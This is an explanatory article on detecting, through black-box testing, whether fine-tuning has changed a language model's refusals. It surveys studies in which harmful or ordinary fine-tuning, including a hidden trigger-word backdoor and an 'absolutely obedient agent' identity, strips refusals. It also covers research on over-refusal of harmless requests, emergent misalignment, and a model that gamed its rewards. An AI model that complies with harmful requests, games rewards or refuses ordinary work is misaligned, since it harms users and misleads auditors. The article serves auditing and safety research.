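# Detecting Fine-Tuning That Has Changed a Model's Safety Behaviour Through Black-Box Testing

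## Fine-tuning, refusals and what a black-box tester can see

Black-box testing of a language model means sending it prompts and reading the replies, without seeing the program that produces them. Testers can use it to check whether a model still handles harmful requests as it did on release. The usual reason for doubt is fine-tuning, the further training that companies give a finished model to adapt it for medicine, law or customer service. Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, and extra safety training can make it refuse harmless questions. The company that did the training can compare the old and new versions. Most other interested people, including customers and many auditors, can see only the replies.

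### How developers make a chat model, and what fine-tuning does to it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). The most expensive stage of making a model is pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting pretrained model does little besides continue text, so it may continue a question with more questions.

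Instruction training teaches the model to answer requests. The developer trains it on example conversations with good replies (supervised fine-tuning), then rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Safety training uses the same techniques, pairing harmful requests with refusals and rewarding the model for declining. In practice, the stages overlap. The chat model that the developer releases is called the reference model because it is the natural standard of comparison for any later changes to it.

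Strictly speaking, instruction and safety training are already fine-tuning. What worries a tester is the training that comes after release. It may be domain fine-tuning, on material from one field or task, or safety fine-tuning, meant to change what the model refuses. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure down compactly. Let θ stand for the released model's weights, and let the training set hold m examples, each with a standing instruction sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and the reply aᵢ that the trainer wants. Fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that solves

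$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Fine-tuning shifts the model's weights until the wanted replies become probable. The training objective has no term for refusals, so if the training set consists of booking dialogues, nothing in the procedure penalises a shift that makes good booking dialogues more likely but also makes the model more likely to explain how to build a bomb. Safety drift is any resulting change in measured safety behaviour, in either direction.

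Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The model then uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-8 adapter holds about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Even a small adapter can have a large effect on behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that two small open models became markedly more willing to fulfil unsafe requests after LoRA training on ordinary question-and-answer data. A tester who sees only a model's replies cannot directly tell whether it was changed by an adapter or by full fine-tuning.

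### Refusals, and the layers that can produce one

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the prompt asks, and the refusal rate is the share of a given set of prompts that a model declines. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a nurse how much paracetamol damages the liver because someone planning an overdose could ask the same question. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. It helps testers to define a safeguard broadly, as any part of a service that blocks or alters harmful output, whether the developer trained it into the model or added it around the model.

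The distinction matters because a user never talks to a bare model. A prompt to a commercial chatbot may pass through five layers on its way to becoming a reply, though the order varies and many services lack one or another:

1. The system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator that the user normally does not see, goes in front of the user's message.
2. An input filter, usually a small classifier, inspects the request and can stop it.
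3. A router chooses which of several models will answer.
4. The chosen model writes the reply.
5. An output filter reads the reply and can cut it off or replace it.

Routers alone can mislead a careful tester. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit, so a tester who sends several hundred prompts may finish with a different model from the one that answered at the start. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was also sending sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to particular models, and a safety test is likely to contain such conversations.

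Filters have also become more elaborate. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI combines safety training with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations and can intervene while it is writing. OpenAI also scans certain conversations to block unsafe output in real time. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that decline requests independently of the model. The developer then receives an ordinary response with a "refusal" marker, which contains no text if the classifier acted early. The page warns that benign cybersecurity and life-science work can trigger these classifiers, so over-refusal can come from a component other than the model.

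A developer can have the service retry a declined request on another model. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of that conversation may go straight to the second model. For instance, when a classifier flagged a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sent it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's interface shows the developer which model answered, but a patient using a hospital website built on the service sees this only if the website displays it.

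Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box access gives no way to study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. A refusal rate measured from outside therefore reflects the whole system, including any filters, and not just the model.

### Who gets to see what

Casper and colleagues borrow their levels of access from software testing. Black-box access lets a tester choose the inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, which for most testers means the probabilities it gave to each token but can also include some internal activations. White-box access gives the tester all of the model's weights, activations and gradients, and lets them fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also describe a separate kind, outside-the-box access, which covers training data,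 code, documentation and internal test results. It does not come automatically with the others; for example, anyone can download an open model's weights without seeing its training data.

An ordinary customer has black-box access, or slightly more where a service returns token probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often restrict outside auditors to black-box queries too, and give them days rather than weeks. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors more access. Even at its lowest level of assurance, they would get several versions of the model, token scores, and a switch to turn the safety classifiers on and off. The switch is very useful because it lets auditors distinguish a change in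 the filters from a change in the model. Checks that the public gets the same model the auditors tested begin at the next level.

Regulators have stronger claims to access, at least on paper. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access may include the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The provider already has all of this, along with the training records. With open models, though, knowledge of the training is usually split between the original developer, who trained the released model, and the vendor who adapted it, and neither necessarily knows what the other did.

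*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system in use. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how that system behaves in practice, but this holds only for the prompts the tester sent, on the day of the test. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it. Still, for some purposes it is right to test the whole service, including its filters and system prompt. If the service gives a patient dangerous advice, it hardly matters to the patient which part failed, though it matters a great deal to anyone investigating the cause.

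### Three questions about one hospital chatbot

A tester who suspects harmful fine-tuning is asking whether the served model has changed, whether its safety behaviour has changed, and whether fine-tuning was the cause. It is easy to assume that a yes to one question means a yes to the next.

Suppose a hospital buys a patient chatbot that the vendor built on an open model anyone can download. The download is the reference model, and whatever runs behind the hospital's website is the tested model. The vendor fine-tunes the model on discharge letters and, in the same week, adds a line to the system prompt stating that all users are clinicians. A tester then sends two hundred questions about overdoses and forged prescriptions, and the chatbot answers far more of them than the reference model does. With the added line removed, the fine-tuned model refuses as often as the reference model. The served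 model and its safety behaviour have both changed, but the fine-tuning did not cause the change in safety behaviour.

The vendor might instead fine-tune the model on the same letters without changing its refusals, in which case there is no safety drift to explain. Or it might install a strict input filter and leave the weights untouched, so that patients get many more refusals even though the model is the same.

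Change detection tests only whether two samples of output come from the same model. Even that is harder than it sounds, because honest providers do not all serve a given model in the same way. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for catching substituted models, starts from this observation.

### Two results from 2023

Much of the concern about fine-tuning goes back to experiments by Qi and colleagues. Unlike a black-box tester, they did the fine-tuning themselves and then measured its effect. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 served as the judge, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

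Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of under $0.20 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat in the same way took five training steps and raised its rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. Screening the training data for harmful content would not be enough to prevent such changes. Another ten examples, which contained nothing toxic but trained the model to take on a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent", raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 0% to 87.3%.

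Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the harmfulness rate, and this is the result most relevant to hospitals and help desks. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns other things, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. Mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data helped, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate never fell below 19.7%.

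Two details in these experiments should worry a black-box tester more than the headline figures. The harmfulness rate of the untouched GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 0% to 5.5% on the same 330 instructions, depending on the wording around them. Qi and colleagues therefore kept the system prompt fixed in every before-and-after comparison, which an outsider often cannot do. They also trained one model to give harmful responses only when three "magic words" followed the request. Its harmfulness rate was 63.3% with those words and 4.2% without them, close to the original model's 1.8%.

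These were single training runs on models that are now old. Later work has extended them to other models and tasks. Using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can change the size of the damage.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested OpenAI's models with only the access a customer has. They put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%, but a difference of six questions is weak evidence of a change. When they wrapped the questions in a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to stop a model from refusing, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% in March to 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them.

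OpenAI had labelled the two versions by date, so nobody doubted that something had changed, and GPT-4's safety behaviour clearly had. Chen and colleagues could only guess at the cause, but thought OpenAI had probably deployed "a stronger safety layer" in June. That could mean new training, a new filter or both, and the replies are consistent with any of these.

The same paper reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers, and many readers concluded that the model was decaying. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that a change in behaviour is not a change in capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which developers do not repeat, whereas fine-tuning is cheap and frequent and can bring out or suppress a capability. Chen and colleagues had at first tested only primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite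 numbers, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was doing the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues later added composites, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two findings are compatible because the reply had used only composites without small factors, which are the hard ones.

The same distinction applies to refusals. A version of GPT-4 that answers 5% of sensitive questions, down from 21%, has probably lost none of the relevant knowledge. Conversely, Stanford HAI's policy brief on the Qi experiments, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), suggests that the fine-tuning taught the models no new harmful behaviour and mostly exposed behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

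Later studies have extended the tracking of live services. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which is based on 248,400 queries to five providers' models, distinguishes between a provider changing how it serves the same model and a provider using the same name for a different model.

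## How fine-tuning changes what a model refuses

Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, as the experiments of 2023 suggested, but there are enough exceptions that a tester should not assume it. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan et al., 2026) examined 100 models. Some were medical and legal fine-tunes already in wide use, and others were controlled adaptations of open models, tested alongside the originals. Nobody intended the fine-tuning to weaken safety, but its effects were large, and models frequently improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. Two testers using different benchmarks could therefore disagree about whether the same model had become safer.

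### Medical models

Several groups have compared medical models with the models they came from, and their results can diverge widely. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese, found a clear loss of safety. Five language models wrote questions that would breach one of 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, and the team kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of five other models refused. Language models then turned these into conversations that start innocently and escalate. The final test has 2,345 three-turn conversations. Two judges score every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the benchmark averages their scores.

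The 22 models in the test included II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B-Preview, which their developer had fine-tuned from Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and its medical version 4.50. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter models, from 6.40 to 4.85. A test that asked only single questions might have missed much of this, since the median score across all the models fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third, though part of that fall reflects how harmlessly the conversations begin. Both pairs come from one developer and one model family, so they are weak evidence about medical training in general.

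*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found no overall effect of medical fine-tuning across 14 pairs of models. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient room and received 270 harmful commands, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or handing one patient another's medication. A judge decided whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The medical model had the lower violation rate in 7 of the 14 pairs. On average, its rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.451).

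The results varied by model family. The UltraMedical models broke fewer principles than their general-purpose counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models broke more. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, broke more than its counterpart in the 4-billion-parameter size and fewer in the 27-billion-parameter size.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for two of these families. On its high-risk medical questions, an UltraMedical model built on Llama 3.1 8B had an unsafe-response rate 59.6 percentage points higher than its starting model's. Aloe-Beta's rate was 35.8 points lower than its starting model's (23.9% against 59.7%).

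The choice of reference model probably accounts for much of Aloe's good result. The benchmark compared Aloe-Beta with the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to refuse, so almost any instruction training would look like an improvement. The paper credits the safety-focused medical examples in Aloe's training data. They may well have helped, but this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of instruction training in general. UltraMedical's reversal is harder to explain. The two tests involve quite different requests, so the model may be better at declining robot commands and worse at declining medical questions.

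Medical training can also affect safety without changing what a model refuses, so a tester who counted only refusals would miss the effect. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six safety measures, which included coping with contradictory information, withstanding emotional pressure and treating demographic groups fairly.

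### Booking support and other everyday uses

The largest drop in refusals after harmless training is reported in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, in which Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages. They then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a standard set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. The share of strong refusals, averaged across models, fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the models gave harmful answers instead.

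Choudhari and Singh also varied the training data. The damage was worst when they left customers' personal details in the messages. In those runs, more than a tenth of the replies were harmful and also leaked personal information. When asked philosophical questions, the models often replied about bookings, and those trained with personal details sometimes included them in these replies. An outside tester might find this easier to interpret than missing refusals, because many things can lower a refusal rate, but a model that answers a philosophical question with somebody's booking details was probably trained on booking data.

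Fine-tuning on some domains has a smaller effect. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on health, legal and financial material and gave them 200 direct harmful requests. TinyLlama refused none of them even before fine-tuning, so the test could not show any loss. The other two models became more likely to answer in 11 of 12 combinations of model, domain and data, but only by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest change was in Gemma-2 2B, which answered 1.5% of the requests before healthcare training and 11.8% after. Legal training changed the rate by less than two percentage points in both models.

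Much of Paramkusham's data was exam questions, contract clauses and classification tasks, whereas the booking data was real conversations. This difference may partly explain the gap, but the two studies also used different models, requests and scoring, so comparing them cannot show whether it does. *SafeTune* (2026), which covers 16 pairings of model and domain, recommends measuring each deployed model instead of inferring its drift from the domain.

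Vendors can fine-tune filters as well as chat models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied guard models, the language models that many services use to screen requests and replies. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the same everyday instructions that Qi and colleagues used, raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%. A retrained filter can therefore make a whole service more permissive.

### The same lessons in nine languages

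The studies so far changed the subject of the training data and usually much else. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, kept the content the same and changed the language. They generated 1,000 everyday prompts with replies, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated the set into eight more languages. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each version. With repeat runs, variations in the settings and the six originals, the total came to 357 models.

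For the smallest model in each family, these are the shares of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests that the model answered when the requests were in English:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

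Fine-tuning on the same thousand Hindi examples made Gemma answer more than twice as many harmful requests and made Qwen answer fewer than half as many. Qwen may not have become safer, because it also answered fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the training had damaged the model generally. Hawkins and colleagues trained fairly aggressively in these runs. With gentler training, Gemma changed less, but the share of harmful requests it answered still rose to between 36.8% and 44.8%.

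Testing in English alone would have missed some of the worst cases. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma hardly changed when trained and tested in English. After training in Portuguese, it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had. A clinic in Lisbon could buy such a model based on an English safety report. All the models in the study had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the larger ones generally changed less. Large commercial models may well change less too, but this study did not test any.

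### What extra safety training does

Safety fine-tuning usually makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, but it often makes the model refuse harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. Testers check for over-refusal with harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How can I smash my exam next week?"

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, trained versions of a small Llama model on 100,000 examples each, varying the share that came from safety datasets. With no safety data, the model refused 63% of the harmless questions in the XSTest benchmark. With 40% safety data it refused 84%, and with only safety data it refused 97%. The 63% figure is strangely high for a model that received no safety examples in this training, so the trend is more informative than the levels. They attribute the increase to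 the similarity of the refusals in safety datasets, which pair very varied requests with a few stock replies, so the model learns to give those replies too readily.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a safety dataset into its stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the explanation that follows, then fine-tuned pretrained models on different arrangements of the two parts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions when its training refusals opened with the stock statement. Moving the statement to the end raised this to 60%, and removing it raised it to 71%. When the explanations also named specifically what was wrong with the request, the model answered 80%.

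These gains came with little loss of safety. When Kim and Kim dropped the stock statement, compliance with one set of harmful requests stayed at 2%, and compliance with another rose from 2% to 6%. They conclude that a standard opening teaches a model to react to words like "blow up" whether the object is a house or a balloon. Two vendors could therefore add the same number of refusals to their training data and end up with very different rates of over-refusal. However, both experiments started from pretrained models, so they are more direct evidence of how safety training creates over-refusal than of what happens when a vendor adds safety training to a finished chat model.

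Fine-tuning on data labelled as safety data can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Paramkusham trained Gemma-2 2B on replies that human raters had preferred, taken from a well-known dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's rate of answering harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 24.5%, apparently because most of the preferred replies were helpful answers and few were refusals. When such replies were mixed into financial training data, three runs that differed only in their random seed ended with rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. A vendor could therefore truthfully tell customers that it had added safety data, even if doing so had made the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

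Some developers reduce refusals on purpose, for instance so that security researchers can analyse malware or biomedical laboratories can ask about dangerous pathogens. If the developer succeeds, the model answers more questions in that field and refuses as before elsewhere. The booking models, by contrast, lost refusals across a general set of harmful topics unrelated to bookings, so a selective change gives a tester some reason to suspect that it was deliberate. However, switching off a filter for approved customers can produce much the same pattern.

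A prompt can also cause severe over-refusal without any further training. Nakao and Takemoto added two reminders to behave as a responsible AI, one in the system prompt and one after each command. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma refused 7.0% of harmless robot commands without the reminders and 96.3% with them. Refusal rates barely changed for most other models.

### Emergent misalignment

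In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, with no other instruction, and it began to misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from lost refusals. A model that has lost refusals gives harmful help when asked, whereas an emergently misaligned model may volunteer something harmful in reply to an innocent question. Emergent misalignment appears in many model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning trains only the smallest possible adapter.

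Models that become misaligned through narrow fine-tuning can give misaligned answers fairly often on other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned through narrow training on medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject eight times each. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the finance model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%.

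The same paper measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's preference towards the misaligned reply in 50 pairs, each containing one misaligned and one acceptable reply. The pairs came from the medical model's output, yet the finance model shifted towards the misaligned reply in all 50 and the sports model in 49, by amounts similar to the medical model's. On ten held-out pairs, each model shifted towards the misaligned reply in nine. Fine-tuning on three different subjects seems to have produced much the same change, although the held-out set was small.

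An ordinary medical vendor with sound data is unlikely to cause changes this severe, but a vendor may not know its data is bad. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes fine-tuning two models on medical advice while varying the subtly harmful share from 0% to 100%. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, while correct advice had a far smaller effect. Training that involves no bad advice can also cause misbehaviour. The paper recounts a case in which a model learned to game its rewards during routine coding training and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code.

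Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Some think that a pretrained model already contains something like a villainous character, learned from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning strengthens it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the best evidence for this view. Researchers have found internal features that predict the misbehaviour and can switch it on and off, and different harmful datasets push models towards a shared internal direction. Soligo and colleagues offer a reason why training would produce general misbehaviour. They found that being bad in general is a more stable solution than being bad only about medicine, and fits the training data better.

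Others put more weight on the intent or context that the data implies, or on properties of the training process. These explanations are not obviously incompatible, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says that nobody has been able to test them against one another, in part because the experiments use different training setups. It offers a common benchmark that covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, so that researchers can subtract the effects of fine-tuning itself.

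Fine-tuning on harmful advice also made models more compliant, so a refusal test may catch some emergently misaligned models. It will miss any that still refuse to explain how to make a bomb but give reckless financial advice. To find those, a tester has to ask many ordinary, open-ended questions.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

The simplest explanation, that fine-tuning makes the model worse at everything, including refusing, cannot account for every case. It may be what happened to the smallest Qwen model, but Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between changes in general ability and changes in safety. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of drift after multilingual fine-tuning, one model became clearly better at its training task, summarising news, but its rate of unsafe replies in Korean still rose by 4.5 percentage points.

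A more specific explanation concerns the first words of a reply. Because a model writes token by token, the probability of a whole reply, a, to a prompt, x, is the product

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Once a reply has begun "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is nearly certain to follow. Safety training can therefore produce refusals mainly by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens, with little need to change the later ones. Paramkusham cites work by Qi and others which found that safety training is often "shallow" in this sense. If so, ordinary fine-tuning data could undo it easily, because replies in such data usually begin with the answer. This also fits Kim and Kim's finding that moving the stock phrase away from the beginning had a large effect on over-refusal. Shallowness would explain why refusals are fragile, but not why fine-tuning on Hindi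 lessons made one model more compliant and another less.

Another explanation is that each training step on harmless data moves the weights slightly, and these small moves add up if many of them share a component that favours harmful answers. On this view, the direction of the change matters more than its size. *Lost in Refusal* tested this using a fine-tuning run that had raised the rate of unsafe Korean replies by 14.1 points. Two random changes to the weights, each as large as the real one in every part of the model, moved the rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. Applying a quarter of the real change still raised the rate by 4.0 points on average over three runs, without a detectable loss on the training task.

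Measurements from inside the models are also evidence against explaining changes in refusal by distance alone. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the internal direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. English training moved it furthest in five of six models, yet often left their behaviour closest to the original's. The smallest movements went with the largest increases in compliance in both Llama models, while small movements went with more refusals in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models.

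The most contested question is whether safety occupies a part of the model that training could leave alone. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, argue that much of it does. They work with activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt, and identify a small set of directions among them that control refusal. If B is a matrix whose columns are those directions and Δh is the change that a training step makes to the activations, then

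$$\text{interference} = \frac{\lVert B B^{\top} \Delta h \rVert}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}$$

The numerator is the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. A score of 0 means none of the change from training lies along them, and a score of 1 means all of it does.

When Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, interference rose sharply, harmful prompts activated the refusal directions less and less, and the directions themselves rotated. The model complied with more harmful requests as these changes progressed. Asif and Amiri conclude that training had displaced and distorted the refusal mechanism, not merely made the model forget how to refuse. They then fine-tuned models with a penalty on any change along the refusal directions. These models learned their new tasks about as well as models fine-tuned with other methods and complied with harmful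 requests about as rarely as the originals.

Ponkshe and colleagues, whose work Paramkusham summarises, reached the less hopeful conclusion that the directions in the weights that matter for safety cannot be cleanly separated from those that matter for general ability. One of Paramkusham's own results fits this. Adding a safety adapter to the fine-tuned Gemma left its refusals roughly unchanged but lowered its score on a truthfulness test by a further 3.8 points.

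The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Ponkshe and colleagues studied weights, while Asif and Amiri studied activations, and a method can protect most of a model's refusals even if the separation is imperfect. The detailed measurements in *RefusalGuard* also come from training on harmful examples. It is reasonable to guess that training on five thousand booking messages distorts the same mechanisms in the same way, but the paper does not test this.

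### Consequences for a tester

Fine-tuning can lower a model's refusal rate, raise it or leave it unchanged, so no single change in refusals shows that a model has been fine-tuned. An outsider who knows only the domain can't use the explanations above to predict which will happen. Someone who hears that a chatbot has had medical training should expect its safety behaviour to have changed, but shouldn't assume a direction.

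The test therefore has to detect both increases and decreases in refusals. It needs harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, both inside the model's field and well outside it. It should use the languages the service's users write in and include some multi-turn conversations, as well as open-ended questions that might expose emergent misalignment. The reference model also has to leave room for change, which TinyLlama did not.

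Results are best separated by language and type of request, because increases and decreases can cancel out when pooled. After Hindi training, the small Llama model in Hawkins and colleagues' study answered 50.5% of harmful requests in English, up from 34.5%, while its rate in Hindi fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. A tester who pooled equal numbers of English and Hindi prompts would have seen a rise of about three points and might well have dismissed it as noise.

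## Comparing refusals with those of the original model

The central test for safety drift is to send the same prompts to the reference model and the tested model and compare their refusals prompt by prompt. The tested model's refusal rate alone is not enough, because a model that refuses 73% of a set of harmful requests may have lost refusals, gained them or not changed, depending on how the reference model responds to the same set.

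### Running the comparison

The tester first chooses the reference model. It should be the instruction-trained release that the vendor fine-tuned, in the same size and version, not a pretrained model like the one in the Aloe-Beta comparison.

Both models then get the same prompts under the same settings, including the maximum reply length, the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token (at zero, it always takes the most probable one). The system prompt alone can change refusals as much as fine-tuning does. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight models with requests for help with research misconduct. Adding a reminder about responsible research to the system prompt raised the refusal rate from 58% to 86%.

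The system prompt affects some models' refusal rates much more than others'. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried four alternative system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. If the vendor's system prompt is hidden, the tester can run the reference model with several plausible ones and report the range of refusal rates.

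The next step is to label each reply. The simplest labels are "refusal" and "answer", but many replies fit neither. Weidener and colleagues used five labels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no real response. Half of the 18 leading models they tested often gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest requests, which two labels would have hidden. The last label is especially important for fine-tuned models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions responded to harmful requests with a single letter, which is not a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm. The same judge should score both models' replies without knowing which model wrote them, because judges also make mistakes.

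Finally, the tester pairs the two labels for each prompt and counts the prompts on which the models differ.

### What each group of prompts reveals

Plainly harmful requests can reveal lost refusals only if the reference model refuses them. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 biology requests that any well-trained model should decline and sent each request five times to each of 19 models. Seven models refused all 75 times. Three refused only once, so they would make poor references, like TinyLlama.

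Testers can detect over-refusal by sending harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The main part of *RefusalBench* is 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task stays the same within a set, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to one from a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate for the harmless version rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. The rate for the most dangerous version was 100% for both models, so a tester who had sent only those requests would have reported no change.

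Borderline requests leave room for the refusal rate to rise or fall after fine-tuning. Meguimtsop and Acuna used a benchmark with 270 research scenarios, each written as one legitimate request and four requests for misconduct, ranging from most overt to most covert. Models refused 85% of the most overt requests and 33% of the most covert. When asked directly, they identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct, so they could recognise the misconduct in many of the requests they did not refuse. However, a model's decisions on borderline requests are less stable, so a set made up entirely of them would be noisy.

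Prompts in several languages can reveal drift that English prompts miss, as they did for the Gemma model trained in Portuguese. They should be translations of the same requests, so that differences in subject aren't mistaken for differences between languages. Multi-turn conversations can reveal a model that declines a direct request but gives in gradually. They are harder to pair, because the two models may reply differently to the first message, making the conversations different by the second. The tester can write all the user's messages in advance, or insert the same earlier replies for both models. Either way, the whole conversation counts as one case.

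Testing prompts from the suspected domain alongside unrelated ones shows how far a change extends. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that pushed it towards unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that cited sex, religion or another protected characteristic rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

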